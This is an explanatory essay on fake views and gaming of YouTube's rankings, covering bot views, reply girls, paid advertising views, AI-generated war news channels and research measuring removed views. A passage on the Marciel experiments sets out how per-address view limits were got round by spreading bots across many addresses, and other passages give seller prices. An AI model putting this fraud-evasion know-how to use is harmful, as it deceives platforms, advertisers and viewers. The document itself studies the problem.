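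Much better evidence dates from 9 March 2012, when someone on a forum for dubious marketing methods posted a free program for generating YouTube views. It exploited a weakness in the software interface that YouTube provided for smartphones. Companies had previously charged for views made this way, but now anyone could produce them. According to Eördögh's *YouTube saved! How bots nearly destroyed the site*, videos with inflated counts occupied the front page for eight days. One, a declaration of love for the singer Taylor Swift, had more than 10 million views. Even Ray William Johnson, then the site's most popular creator, struggled to get a place there. YouTube then fixed the weakness, which suggests that the problem was real.

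The Daily Dot's *How botting works on YouTube* explained how to recognise a video with views from bots. If 10 million people had really watched it, more than 10,000 of them should have clicked "like" or "dislike". The article also treated millions of views from smartphones as proof of bots. The first test works only if the person who bought the views didn't also buy likes. The second relied on the fact that few people watched YouTube on phones in 2012, and today it would wrongly flag ordinary popular videos.

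The creator of a video with plainly fake views was not necessarily responsible for them. Eördögh reported in *YouTube botting wars intensify* that pranksters were inflating the view counts of seemingly random videos for fun, as well as those of videos complaining about bots. William Hyde, who presented news about YouTube on his channel, found that his own report on the problem had more than 4 million views. Since the previous year, some users had also been sending bots to their enemies' videos, hoping that YouTube would remove the videos.

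The Daily Dot described chat logs in which someone allegedly planned to frame critics by buying fake views for their videos. Within days of that person's alleged purchase, three videos by one critic reached the front page with suspiciously high view counts. Another critic asked YouTube to demote his video because it was taking a place from somebody else. If YouTube punishes every creator whose views are fake, their enemies can cheaply buy views to get them punished, but if it only deletes the views, creators who buy their own risk little.

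### The 2 billion views removed in 2012

In December 2012 YouTube removed more than 2 billion views from a few record companies' channels. *YouTube strips Universal and Sony of 2 billion fake views* (Hoffberger) reported that Universal lost more than 1 billion, Sony/BMG more than 850 million and RCA 159 million. The headline called all of these views fake, and other outlets repeated the story. The claim seemed plausible because, on the same day, YouTube had taken down videos by hundreds of other users and told them it was enforcing its policy on view counts.

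YouTube removed most of the views because it had decided to stop crediting channels with views of "dead videos", meaning videos no longer live on the channel. Over the previous three years, Universal and Sony had moved thousands of music videos to Vevo, a service they owned together. Techdirt's *No, The Major Labels Didn't Fake 2 Billion YouTube Views* (2012) explained that people had really watched these videos, and that YouTube had removed the views only from the labels' old channels.

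The American Conservative's *The Record Label YouTube Gamesmanship That Wasn't* quotes figures that the music magazine Billboard obtained. YouTube classed 1.5 million of the two labels' views as spam, which is less than 0.1% of the 2 billion. Across the whole site, YouTube removed 1.3 billion views as spam, and the labels accounted for about 0.1% of those.

Even the 1.5 million views did not necessarily all come from bots. A YouTube spokesman told Billboard that the company's "de-spamming" also covered videos that started automatically and videos in windows the viewer might never have seen. Such views can come from a badly designed web page as well as from a promoter. Like fake engagement, they add to the count without an interested viewer, but they do not show that a record company paid for them.

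The channels' contents support the innocent explanation. After the removal, Universal's channel had only five videos, none of them a song, and Sony's had none. Under the new rule, a channel that has lost nearly all its videos should lose nearly all its views. Hoffberger found in *Why did YouTube purge another 2.5 billion views from Universal Music?* that further removals in early 2013 had reduced Universal's view total to 582,000.

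In January 2013 YouTube also removed 156 million views from Lady Gaga's Vevo channel, a loss that the move to Vevo does not obviously explain. YouTube declined to comment on the later removals. Hoffberger noted that Billboard, the main source for the innocent explanation, began using YouTube views in its singles chart eight weeks after publishing it. That is some reason to doubt Billboard's independence, but a senior label executive had also confirmed that the videos moved. The case is therefore poor evidence of large-scale fraud by the labels, and it does not show how many views other people faked.

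### Reply girls and suggested videos

The "reply girls" gamed YouTube's suggested videos with a method that needed no bots. They were young women who uploaded supposed responses to popular videos, often without having watched them. Eördögh, in *YouTube or boob tube?*, described the procedure:

1. Find a video that is quickly becoming popular.
2. Record a short response in a low-cut top, with a thumbnail that shows little else.
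3. Copy all the tags from the popular video, so that YouTube suggests the response beside it.
4. Repeat this five to fifteen times a day.

Copying the tags put the response in front of viewers, and the thumbnail persuaded some of them to click. YouTube relied on uploaders to describe their videos honestly and then treated clicks as a sign of interest. The reply girls appear to have copied tags mechanically. When the gaming group Yogscast replaced a video's tags with an insult aimed at them on 31 January 2012, they copied the insult and responded as usual.

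Real people clicked on the videos, but most left within seconds and unusually many clicked dislike, which were better signals of what they thought. Alejandra Gaitan, who started the trend in July 2011, still had more than 12 million views by February 2012, and Megan Lee Heart, who started a month after her, had 36 million.

Gaitan said she had lived below the poverty line for seven years and wanted to earn money on her own. Other YouTubers guessed that Heart made between $10,000 and $40,000 a month at the peak. Gaitan said she had earned a similar amount, though YouTube's rules prevented her from giving an exact figure. Several successful men, including Ray William Johnson, had also used misleading thumbnails of women. But the campaign in early 2012 was mainly against the women, and two of them reported that it had led to bullying, hate and death threats.

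In March 2012 YouTube began to rely more on watch time in its suggestions. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* acknowledged that thumbnails and titles can mislead, but did not mention the reply girls. Eördögh's *YouTube seeks to shut down reply girls* treated the change as a response to them and added that YouTube had labelled them as spam. That explanation is partly right, although by Goodrow's account the change was not only about them.

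The change did not end the practice. Eördögh reported in *Why YouTube's reply girls are here to stay* that some of the women had returned by manipulating tags more heavily. Heart uploaded 19 videos of under two minutes to a new channel in one day. The channel reached 766,000 views in a little over a week, or roughly 100,000 a day. Her earlier channel had averaged somewhat less than 200,000 a day over about seven months. The new ranking may have made the method less profitable, but a new channel would probably have started more slowly anyway. Ranking by watch time also did not stop uploaders from copying tags.

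### Paid advertising and the 24-hour record

In July 2019 the Indian rapper Badshah's video "Paagal" received 75 million views in 24 hours, passing the record of 74 million held by the Korean group BTS for "Boy With Luv". YouTube usually celebrated new records, but it did not announce this one. Rivals suspected bots and server farms. Badshah and his representatives had bought advertisements from Google and YouTube, according to ThePrint's *Bollywood rapper Badshah sets record with 75 million views/day*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

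The advertisements either contained the music video or directed people to it. If someone watched the video as an advertisement for more than a few seconds, YouTube added a view to the public count, even if that person was waiting for another video and had not chosen the song. YouTube had sold these views, and its own rules treated them as real.

The report does not give the number of views Badshah bought, but a small number would have been enough to decide the record. If advertising supplied only 2% of his 75 million views, or 1.5 million, the remaining 73.5 million would have fallen short of BTS's total, assuming that total contained no advertising views.

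Badshah complained of a double standard, with some justification. Videos by Taylor Swift and the Korean group Blackpink had also run as advertisements, and YouTube had celebrated their records. Bloomberg compared the YouTube totals with the lower figures reported to Nielsen, whose official counts determine royalties, and concluded that many of these videos' views came from advertising. Swift's video had a higher proportion of likes, however, which suggests she depended less on advertising. Badshah could also buy more views for the same money because advertising in India was cheaper.

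Record companies and Google both had reasons to continue the campaigns. Many artists in India demanded a certain number of views in their contracts, so a record company could need the views even if they didn't lead anyone to listen again. Google earned money from every campaign, and the view-count records helped it promote YouTube as a music service. But the records became less impressive once people knew that companies could buy them.

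Later in 2019, YouTube stopped counting paid advertising views in its music charts and 24-hour records. Paine reported in *YouTube removes paid-for plays from charts and 24-hour records* that existing records would stand, so the company did not recalculate the earlier totals that had caused the dispute.

The new rule counted views from "organic" sources, such as searches, direct links, suggestions, Trending and videos embedded on other sites. It excluded advertising views, the most obvious way to buy a viewing record, but it counted embedded views regardless of why the video was on the other site. A view from one of Greenberg's paid blog posts would still have counted. The rule applied only to music charts and viewing records, and YouTube excluded advertising views from Trending separately.

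### AI-generated war news

AI has made it much cheaper to produce videos that attract real clicks. *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*, published in March 2026 by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes 26 channels in Russian and English that posed as news outlets. DFRLab, which investigates online manipulation, found synthetic voices on most of the videos and artificial presenters behind news desks on five channels. One channel published video descriptions that still contained a language model's suggestions for further edits.

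The channels published summaries of both real and invented events. On 2 January 2026 one of them claimed that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv in Ukraine, which had not happened. Several channels covered Armenia and Azerbaijan in the summer of 2025, then switched to Ukraine and later to Iran at about the same time. DFRLab considers this consistent with testing which subjects attracted the most engagement. The channels also used the same videos and thumbnails, and eight of them stopped and resumed posting together, so the case for coordination is strong.

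The method depends on low production costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advertising earns $2 per thousand views. A video that costs $200 to make needs 100,000 views to pay for itself, and one that costs $1 needs 500. The owner of an AI-generated channel can therefore publish hundreds of failures and still profit from a few successes. The reply girls uploaded many cheap videos for the same reason, but each had to record every response herself.

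DFRLab counted more than 1.8 billion lifetime views and nearly 2 million subscribers across the network. One channel accounted for more than a billion of the views. The view total may overstate the audience for AI-generated war news. Some channels were years old, including one from 2007, and DFRLab thinks their owners may have turned them into content farms in 2025. In that case, the total would include views of other videos.

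DFRLab inferred that YouTube's recommender had promoted some of the videos, because their audiences were much larger than the channels' subscriber counts. This is plausible, and DFRLab did not report finding fake views, but it had no record of where the views came from. It saw advertisements on the videos but could not establish whether the channels' owners received advertising revenue. Twenty-three of the 26 channels were still active on 23 March 2026, and similar ones had appeared during DFRLab's research.

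### The line between asking and faking

YouTube currently allows creators to encourage viewers to like, comment on or share a video, or to subscribe. Its *Fake engagement policy* prohibits raising any of these numbers with automatic systems or by showing videos to unsuspecting viewers. It also bans offers to exchange subscriptions, promotion of services that sell views, and content that exists solely to give people an incentive to engage.

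YouTube considers engagement legitimate when a person's "primary intent is to authentically interact with the content", and illegitimate if it results from coercion or deception, or if its only purpose is financial gain. The definition is sensible, but YouTube cannot observe intentions. It has to infer them from which accounts acted, when they acted and what else they did, much as it infers satisfaction from behaviour.

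Some of the cases are easy to judge by these rules. The programs that filled the front page in 2012 were automatic systems, and Greenberg's extra accounts existed to deceive other commenters. His paid blog posts are harder to classify because, although the blogger acted for money, a reader who pressed play may have sincerely wanted to watch. A reply girl's viewers also chose to click, but a misleading thumbnail had influenced them. The policy covers tricking people into watching another video, for instance with a misleadingly labelled link inside a video.

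Advertising is the most awkward case. Someone who is shown a music video as an advertisement before the video they selected is, in an ordinary sense, an unsuspecting viewer. YouTube itself sells these advertisements. In 2019 it dealt with the problem by changing what its charts counted, but it still let record companies buy the advertisements.

The policy also makes creators responsible for any promoter they hire. Without this rule, a company could pay a firm like Greenberg's and deny knowing what the firm did. YouTube usually gives a warning for a first violation and may close a channel after three strikes in 90 days, or immediately in a severe case. It also removes spam accounts and artificial traffic from the counts. But it still has to distinguish a creator's hired promoter from someone who sends fake views to get the creator punished.

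### Failures and allegations involving Trending

Trending's best-known failure was promoting a 2018 video that called David Hogg an actor. TheWrap's *Florida Shooting Conspiracy Video Tops YouTube* reports that the video had about 200,000 views before YouTube removed it. The video reused a CBS Los Angeles interview with Hogg from the previous year, which explains the authoritative news footage that YouTube blamed for the misclassification.

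An uploader could exploit such a weakness by adding news footage to a false video. There is no evidence that this uploader did so. There was also a simpler reason to use the interview, since conspiracy theorists cited Hogg's television appearances as evidence against him. YouTube did not report fake views or comments either, so the public evidence does not prove that anyone gamed the ranking.

Political complaints are even harder to assess. In December 2017 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny suggested that the Kremlin had "moles" inside YouTube. According to The Moscow Times' *YouTube Blocks Navalny's Video Call for 'Elections Boycott'* (2017), he cited the rise of pro-government videos in Russia's trending lists and frequent bans on videos critical of the Kremlin. YouTube had just removed his video calling for an election boycott and restored it with an apology, saying the removal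 was a mistake.

Navalny alleged that staff interfered, which would not require any fake engagement. The videos could also have risen because someone bought views or because many Russians watched them, and he offered no evidence to rule out either explanation. *The Kremlin sets its eyes on YouTube* (Ovcharova, 2017) describes a related claim about view counts and removals, not Trending. The blogger Dmitry Ivanov said that YouTube's Russian office deliberately lowered the view counts of videos that contradicted government policy. Ovcharova found this very difficult to verify.

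In Vietnam, people in the entertainment industry complained about low-quality videos on the Trending chart, including offensive music and sexual teasers. VietNamNet's *Trending tells you nothing about what's good* reports that YouTube's local criteria excluded clickbait, so their presence on the chart may mean its filters were failing. But viewers may have enjoyed the videos, so their low quality isn't evidence that anyone manipulated the chart.

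Undetected fake views could have helped a video reach Trending. They would have raised its view count, the speed at which that count was growing and its performance compared with the channel's other uploads, all of which YouTube listed as signals. A given number of purchased views would have raised the last signal most on a small channel. But YouTube also filtered the list and could reject suspicious views, so the published signals don't show that buying views worked.

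The known cases came to light because a marketer boasted, rivals complained or the fake views were obvious. A promoter who bought a moderate number of views for a plausible video would probably have attracted no attention, so nobody can estimate from these reports how common gaming was or how often it got videos onto Trending. YouTube's figure of 1.3 billion views removed as spam doesn't provide a rate either, because YouTube gave it without the total number of views or an estimate of how many fake views it had missed.

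## What outside measurements of Trending and fake views found

Researchers outside YouTube could copy the Trending list several times a day and record how each video's view count changed, but they could not see the weights behind the list or tell which views were fake. Their records describe the listed videos well but are much weaker evidence about why YouTube listed them or how many views they gained from being listed.

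### Three years of Trending lists

The largest record covers Trending's last three years, from 1 July 2022 to 30 June 2025. Goncalves and Ng requested the list for each of 104 countries four times a day through YouTube's public data interface. Each request returned up to 200 videos with their ranks, view counts and comment counts. They obtained 98% of the planned snapshots, which contain 78.4 million entries for 726,627 different videos.

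When videos first appeared on Trending, they had a median of 437,571 views and 765 comments. Half the videos had fewer views than the median, so it was not an entry requirement. The median combines very large and very small countries, and the view counts are worldwide totals because YouTube doesn't publish views by country. A video on the Canadian list could have received most of its views in the United States.

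Videos stayed on the list for a median of about nine days, and 91% stayed for at least 48 hours. But one table in the paper greatly exaggerates the longest stays. Its "days" column gives 147 for a MrBeast video that was first on the US list on 1 December 2024 and last on it on 6 January 2025, 36 days later. Four snapshots a day for 37 days would make 148, so the column almost certainly counts snapshots. The mistake is still in the version Goncalves and Ng published in May 2026, which also says in the text that seven MrBeast videos each stayed for over 140 days. The real maximum was about five weeks. The data scientist Ammar Alyousfi found something similar for 2019, when six videos lasted 30 days, according to The Hustle's *A data scientist analyzed 70k+ of YouTube's trending videos*.

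The nine-day median doesn't seem to have the same problem. The 78.4 million entries come to 108 per video. The average video trended in 2.26 countries, so it appeared in about 48 snapshots per country, or 12 days' worth. A 12-day average is plausible alongside a nine-day median because a few long stays raise the average.

Sports organisations had the most videos on the US list. The NFL had 323, the NBA 253 and NBC Sports 140, while Ryan Trahan, an individual creator, came 19th with 73. MrBeast had seven of the ten videos that stayed on the US list longest and six of the eleven that trended in the most countries, though he was not among the top twenty channels by number of videos.

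Sports dominated only the ranking of channels in the US list, although Goncalves and Ng write that it dominated the list. By category, sports came fourth with 14.6% of videos, behind gaming, entertainment and music. The top twenty channels had 2,180 videos between them, or about 6% of the US total. That total was about 36,000, based on their report that 7,309 gaming videos made up 20.21% of it.

They also found no US videos in categories such as Trailers, Movies and Shorts, and took this as a sign that YouTube emphasised content with mass appeal. But the first trailer for the game *Grand Theft Auto VI* trended in 103 countries under the Gaming category, so the empty categories may reflect how videos are labelled more than what YouTube favoured.

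The main limitation is that the dataset contains only videos that reached the Trending list. The NFL's 323 videos could mean that YouTube favoured the league, or that the league uploaded many popular clips. To tell which, a researcher would also need the NFL's other uploads, and other channels' videos that gained views as quickly but never trended.

### Whether the list brought views

Promoters would have had a strong reason to game Trending if a place on it multiplied a video's audience. Goncalves and Ng write that trending videos get "50-100x view amplification" compared with other videos, citing a 2014 paper. That paper doesn't contain the figure, and its method could not have produced it.

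In *Trending Videos* (2014), Barjasteh, Liu and Radha studied data from 2012, three years before YouTube launched the Trending list. YouTube's data interface then offered a feed of videos labelled as trending, some of which had only a few hundred views. The researchers first followed 3,922 videos from this feed, checking each one every 40 minutes. About 8% passed a million views, and more than 40% reached 100,000.

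They then followed about 2,000 trending videos and 2,000 newly uploaded ones over the same four weeks. About 90% of the trending videos received at least 10,000 views, while none of the new uploads did. The new uploads received more than 90% of their views within two days, but the trending videos kept gaining views for much longer.

Trending videos and the others were very different before the feed could have had any effect. Among uploaders of trending videos, 84% had more than 100 subscribers, compared with 16% of uploaders of the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a typical trending video gets 500,000 views and would have got 450,000 without the label, while a typical new upload gets 5,000. The trending video has 100 times as many views as the new upload, but the label increased its views by only 11%. A fair estimate of the label's effect would compare videos growing at nearly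 the same rate, some that just made the list and some that just missed it.

Barjasteh and colleagues also examined whether viewers of one trending video went on to watch another, by testing whether the first video's past views improved predictions of the second's (Granger causality). Among 62 videos with more than 5 million views each, 192 links were significant at the 5% level. But 62 videos form 3,782 ordered pairs, and about 189 of these would pass such a test by chance, so the result is hardly evidence that the videos influenced one another.

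In 2018, YouTube's chief business officer, Robert Kyncl, told the creator Caspar Lee that Trending had less impact on views than people might believe and that most views came from recommendations, according to The Verge's *YouTube’s trending tab is there to lure in new users, not views*. Kyncl had a reason to play down Trending to creators who felt left out, but his claim is consistent with YouTube's statement that few people watched the videos on its earlier popularity page. He did not say how many views a place on Trending added.

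### The Coffee Break study

Many creators believed that they needed more views than television companies to reach Trending. In May 2019 Stephen, who runs the YouTube channel Coffee Break and gives only his first name, published an analysis that supported this belief. He compared how many views videos from traditional media and independent YouTubers had when they reached the list, using data on more than 40,000 trending videos from about 2,000 channels.

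Tubefilter's *Here's How Many Views YouTubers Need To Make It Onto The 'Trending'* (2019) and The Verge's *YouTube's Trending section puts creators at a huge disadvantage over big brands* reported a view threshold for several channels, apparently the lowest view count among each channel's listed videos. The last column below divides this threshold by the channel's 2019 subscriber count to adjust roughly for channel size.

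| Channel | Times on Trending | View threshold | Subscribers | Threshold per 100 subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logan Paul (independent) | 4 | 11 million | 19 million | 58 |
| ESPN (traditional) | 85 | 500,000 | 5 million | 10 |
| Philip DeFranco (independent) | 2 | 1.4 million | 6.3 million | 22 |
| Associated Press (traditional) | 7 | 10,000 | 985,000 | 1 |

Some difference would be expected even if YouTube treated all channels equally. If it was already comparing each video with the channel's other uploads, popular channels would have needed more views. Channel size doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, because the independents' thresholds were also higher relative to their subscriber counts. But subscriber counts are only a rough guide to a channel's usual views. For example, a sports network that uploads many short clips may get few views on most of them.

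The thresholds are also less exact than they look. ESPN trended 85 times and DeFranco only twice, so DeFranco's lowest figure would probably have been lower if he had trended as often under the same rules. Stephen's data also contained only listed videos, so it could not show how many videos with similar view counts YouTube left out.

The figure of 40,000 videos probably counts the same videos several times. Tubefilter reports that the data came from Mitchell Jolly, a computing specialist. *Youtube Dataset Analysis* describes a public dataset by "Mitchell J." with up to 200 trending videos a day for each country, which at the full 200 would make 40,000 entries in about 200 days. NYC Data Science Academy describes a similar dataset from 2020 and 2021 in which roughly 56,000 daily records covered about 9,800 different videos. At that ratio, Stephen's 40,000 entries would cover about 7,000 different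 videos. Tubefilter gives the period as November 2017 to June 2018, while The Verge gives it as roughly 18 months.

Stephen's best evidence of unequal treatment is a comparison between countries. PewDiePie, then one of YouTube's most famous and controversial creators, trended 45 times in Canada but only once in the United States. His popularity relative to his channel's usual performance can't explain the gap, because the channel was the same in both countries. Canadian and American viewers may have reacted differently to his videos, but the countries are similar enough that such a large gap is surprising. The controversial creators Logan Paul and KSI also trended less often in the United States than in countries such as Canada and the United Kingdom.

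Stephen suspected that YouTube had a stronger moderation team in the United States, and PewDiePie agreed. Their explanation would fit the staff check that YouTube described on its help page, but an automatic filter with stricter settings for the United States would have produced the same pattern.

When The Verge asked for comment, a YouTube representative referred it to a recent letter from Susan Wojcicki, the chief executive. In it, Wojcicki wrote that YouTube was "especially careful about the safety of these videos" and promised that creators would make up half of Trending in future. She had discussed the list with the filmmaker Shane Dawson after he complained about it on Twitter in March 2019. In the letter, she gave a reason for keeping controversial creators off Trending but didn't explain why Associated Press videos could appear there with 10,000 views.

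Later data can't show whether the promised quota worked. According to The Hustle, the channel with the most trending videos in Alyousfi's 2019 data was Linus Tech Tips, an independent technology channel, followed by two cooking channels. From 2022 to 2025, sports leagues and broadcasters led the US list. But these are rankings of individual channels, while the quota applied to the whole list, and Goncalves and Ng did not sort all the channels into creators and traditional media.

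### How researchers estimated the number of removed views

None of these datasets identifies fake views. The best outside evidence on them comes from view counts on French news and politics channels, not from Trending. Between January 2021 and May 2022, Castaldo, Frasca and colleagues recorded the view counts of 270,133 videos from 1,064 channels every hour for a week after each video's publication (*Fake views removal and popularity on YouTube*, 2024).

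YouTube doesn't disclose how many views it removes, so the researchers inferred removals from falling view counts. Viewers can only add to a count, so a drop means YouTube has removed views. But this method can underestimate removals because new views offset them. If a video gains 500 views in an hour while YouTube removes 800, the count falls by only 300. If it gains 900, the count rises by 100 and the removal goes undetected.

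To reduce the first error, the team added the views a video would probably have gained during the hour, taken as the lower of its gains in the hours just before and after. If those gains were 450 and 520, the estimate for the first case would be 300 + 450 = 750, close to the true 800.

For the second error, the researchers needed examples of removals that hourly data would hide. They checked 1,934 videos every five minutes for two weeks and used the results to train a classifier, a program that recognises hours with a hidden removal. Its inputs were the views in the 12 hours on either side, the time of day and the age of the video. Compared with the five-minute data, counting only hourly falls missed 56% of the removed views. The full method missed 31% and wrongly added 9%, so it still tends to underestimate the total.

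With this method, Castaldo and colleagues estimated that YouTube removed about 22.5 million views, or 0.5% of the total. The removals affected 90% of the channels and 78.5% of the videos. *Doing data science with platforms crumbs* (2022), an earlier version of the research, reported that 61% of the videos were affected. The team studied the same videos both times but later trained its classifier on a larger five-minute sample. The estimated share of affected videos thus depends considerably on the method, while the estimate of 0.5% of views did not change.

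More than 80% of the removed views came from 20% of the videos, and the rest lost about 20 views each on average. On some channels, removals equalled 40% of real views. Most of these channels belonged to individual YouTubers with much smaller audiences than the big news organisations.

In 2014 YouTube said it would start checking view counts periodically, instead of only scanning views immediately after they occurred. It expected this to affect no more than a "minuscule fraction" of videos. The French figures suggest that by 2021 YouTube was routinely removing views, at least from news and politics videos.

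Castaldo and colleagues call the removed views fake, but their data shows only that YouTube rejected them. Some may have come from videos that started automatically, a kind of view YouTube had counted as spam in the 2012 record-company case. The total also omits any fake views that YouTube never detected, so 0.5% is not an estimate of how common fake views were.

### Why late corrections matter

YouTube usually removed fake views in daily batches. At most hours, it removed a few dozen views on average across the whole sample, but at 5 p.m. it removed more than 16,000. Videos received most of their views on the first day, while removals were concentrated on the second.

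Only about 10% of the removals happened before a video had received 80% of its real views, and 54% happened after the video had stopped gaining views. YouTube may have needed this time to collect evidence. The corrections still make the final count more accurate, but they come too late for a ranking that rewards rapid early growth.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two videos are published at 6 p.m. and each gains 5,000 real views an hour for four hours. A promoter adds 2,500 fake views an hour to the second, so it seems to grow 50% faster. YouTube removes the 10,000 fake views at 5 p.m. the next day, 23 hours after publication. Trending updated about every 15 minutes, so it would have updated about 92 times by then. Anyone who found the second video there during that time would be a real viewer, so YouTube would have no reason to remove their view.

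The top of Trending changed quickly. Castaldo and colleagues looked at the first 20 videos on seven days and found that only 25% were more than a day old. Goncalves and Ng measured a median stay of nine days across a list of up to 200 videos. The two findings are compatible because a video could reach the top on its first day and then spend a week further down.

The example assumes that YouTube ranked Trending videos by their uncorrected view counts, an assumption nobody outside the company could check. YouTube excluded advertising views from Trending but included them in the public count, so it did not simply rank by the public count. It could also have ignored suspicious views when ranking and removed them from the public count later. The delay therefore shows an opportunity for gaming, but not that anyone used it successfully.

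### Why the correlation doesn't prove that fake views work

Channels with more real views also had more removed views. On a logarithmic scale, one count explained 83% of the variation in the other. Castaldo and colleagues argue that the two should be independent if YouTube removed fake views immediately and perfectly. They suggest that fake views may have made videos look popular and so led people and the recommender to promote them.

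But the two numbers would rise together even if fake views had no effect. Suppose YouTube rejects five views in every thousand on all channels, perhaps because of automatic playback. A channel with a million views loses 5,000, and one with 10 million loses 50,000. The correlation is perfect, even though the rejected views attracted no other viewers. Popular videos may also attract more bots.

The researchers also divided the videos by whether YouTube made most of its corrections before or after the fourth day. Videos with later corrections averaged about three times as many views as those with earlier ones, and almost four times as many as videos with no corrections. This is what we would expect if fake views that went uncorrected for longer had more time to attract real viewers.

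Popularity could also have caused the late corrections. A successful video keeps gaining views for longer, which gives YouTube more to reject on the fifth or sixth day. YouTube may also check popular videos more often. An even simpler explanation for the low view counts of uncorrected videos is that they had few views to reject. At a rejection rate of 0.5%, a video with 10,000 views would lose 50 on average, but one with 100 would lose only half a view, so unpopular videos would often have no corrections.

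Castaldo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish a cause. They would need to know when the fake views arrived, and YouTube's data shows at best when they were removed. To help isolate the effect, they also looked for something that affected fake views and was connected with real views only through them, but they found nothing suitable. Researchers can avoid the timing problem by sending fake views to their own videos, as Marciel and colleagues did in 2016.

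### Editorial rules and raw signals

In the 2025 preprint of their paper, Goncalves and Ng called Trending a "ground-truth" reference for studying global attention. They removed this phrase from the published version and wrote that Trending was never a truly neutral representation of culture.

The published description is more accurate. YouTube wanted the Trending list to appeal to a wide range of viewers and show a variety of creators. Its filters, staff and quota can hide what the engagement signals favoured.

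In an example with invented numbers, the engagement signals alone would put 60 clickbait videos among the top 200. The filters catch 50 of them, and ordinary videos take their places. The published list then contains 10 clickbait videos, or 5%, although the signals alone would have given clickbait 30% of the places. A researcher might conclude from the list that the signals rarely rank clickbait highly. Conversely, if a quota brings in videos with weaker engagement, a researcher may attribute to the signals choices that YouTube made for other reasons.

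Trending is therefore a poor test of which videos would have ranked highest on views, comments and growth alone. A better test would compare the published list with the ranking YouTube's software produced before the filters and the quota, but YouTube never released that ranking.

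## What experiments on bought engagement and engagement ranking found

Some researchers have bought or generated fake engagement to measure how much of it platforms let through. Others have compared rankings of real content to find out what people see when a platform ranks by engagement. None of these experiments tested the Trending list.

### Two counters for the same fake views

For *Understanding the Detection of View Fraud in Video Content Portals* (2015), Marciel, Cuevas and colleagues wrote a program that opened a web browser and played videos as a viewer would. They uploaded their own videos under meaningless names so that real people would not find them. As a check, they uploaded 209 videos and left them alone, and these got only 21 views in three months.

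The program first watched one video 100, 400 or 500 times a day from a single IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. YouTube's public counter included none of these views. Dailymotion counted 85% of them even at the highest rate, while Vimeo and two smaller sites counted more than 95%. YouTube counted most views by real people, rejecting 2.4% of 330 views by volunteers from social media and 10.3% of 599 views by people hired on a crowdsourcing site. The 10.3% figure may overstate YouTube's mistakes, because the site has some reason to distrust people paid to watch.

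The team then varied the program's behaviour to find out how YouTube decided which views to count. When one address watched one video, YouTube counted every view up to eight a day, a rapidly shrinking share from nine onwards, and none above 30. YouTube also took into account all the activity from an address. A single daily view normally counted, but not while another program at the same address was watching a different video 30 times a day.

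Using many addresses got around most of this. In groups of 10, 20 and 40 computers, each computer played a video three times a day, and YouTube counted more than 73% of the views. The largest group produced 120 views a day, none of which would have counted from a single address. When a program ran on a busy shared network, YouTube typically counted 60% of its views on working days, but almost none at weekends and on holidays, when there was less traffic from other people to hide the program's activity.

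YouTube took 12 days to start rejecting views from an address it had never seen, compared with one day for an address it already knew. This fits the late corrections that Castaldo and colleagues found on French channels.

YouTube gives uploaders a separate count of the views that included an advertisement. The team's program watched videos 20 times a day for 20 days and played the advertisements in full. YouTube included 7% of these fake views in its public count but, surprisingly, 82% in its advertising count. On Dailymotion the figures were 97% and 72%, so its advertising count was stricter. Castaldo and colleagues describe the YouTube result as better detection on videos without advertising, but both counts came from the same videos.

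To test whether advertisers were charged for the views on the advertising counter, Marciel and colleagues bought advertisements from Google and aimed them at their own videos. On two videos, Google charged them €5.65 for 91 advertisement views by their program, while the public counter showed 25 views. On two others, Google noticed the fraud, suspended the uploader's advertising account and refunded €4.85. The experiment shows that Google charged an advertiser for some views that its public counter had rejected. It does not show that Google paid uploaders who cheated, because the researchers received no money as uploaders. The sums were tiny, and only 5 of the 14 videos in this test attracted any of the team's advertisements. YouTube told the team that it recognised the results as valid.

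The researchers had hidden their videos from real viewers, so they could not learn whether fake views attract real ones. The French data had also left this question open.

### Views from nine sellers

In 2018, for *The Flourishing Business of Fake YouTube Views*, a New York Times reporter made 13 videos from clips of presidential speeches, posted them on a new channel without telling anyone, and ordered thousands of views from nine sellers. Nearly all the orders arrived within about two weeks.

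One seller, Martin Vassilev, delivered 25,000 views in a day. According to Tubefilter, the views cost $134.99, or about $5.40 per thousand, and the count then held steady. Vassilev paid his own supplier about a dollar per thousand. YouTube's filters appear to have caught two other orders of 5,000 views each. One of these orders was for "high retention" views, which are supposed to look like viewers who stay with a video, and it cost $40, or $8 per thousand, which was more than Vassilev charged.

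The reporter recorded the view counts for at least 30 days and then showed the videos to YouTube. YouTube said the sellers had exploited two weaknesses that it had already fixed. Later that day he ordered more views from six of the same sellers. Within a week, four had delivered the full amount.

According to its sales records, another company, Devumi, sold 196 million YouTube views over three years for more than $1.2 million, or about $6 per thousand. Nearly all of those views were still included in the videos' public view counts in 2018.

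The benefit to buyers is less clear. A retired professor paid a publicity company $8,400 to promote two videos about her poetry. The company bought 55,000 views for each video from Devumi, at $270 per video. The views stayed, but her book sales did not increase. But Carlton Bynum, who sold views, said that bought views had moved his own product reviews up YouTube's search results, which then brought him real viewers. If he is right, this is the kind of effect that Marciel and colleagues could not detect. However, Bynum had a financial interest in the claim, and YouTube replied that views were only one of many factors in search.

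YouTube also told Tubefilter that it had additional safeguards to limit the effect of fake views on its other systems. A bought view could therefore stay on the public counter without helping the video's ranking. YouTube said it worked to keep fake views below 1% of the total, which, at several billion views a day, would still allow tens of millions of fake views a day.

### The Inversion

At one point in 2013, YouTube had as much traffic from bots as from people, according to the company. Some employees feared that its fraud detector would start to classify fake traffic as real and real traffic as fake. Engineers called this prospect "the Inversion".

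The fear makes sense if the detector learns what is normal from the traffic itself. YouTube describes its tools as anomaly detection, which means looking for unusual activity. In a hypothetical example, 95 of every 100 views come from people, who watch for varying lengths of time, and five come from bots that always stop after 40 seconds, so the bots stand out. If bots supply 60 of every 100 views, stopping after 40 seconds becomes the most common behaviour, and a detector that keeps relearning from current traffic may begin to treat people as the anomaly. Engineers can guard against this by training the detector on views they have verified some other way, but that requires a reliable source of such views.

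YouTube employees feared the Inversion, but the Times did not report that it happened. YouTube blamed the surge in bots on an attack and made changes that reduced it. The risk depends on the proportion of fake traffic, so a detector that works well when fakes are rare may not work when they are common.

### Purchase tests on seven platforms

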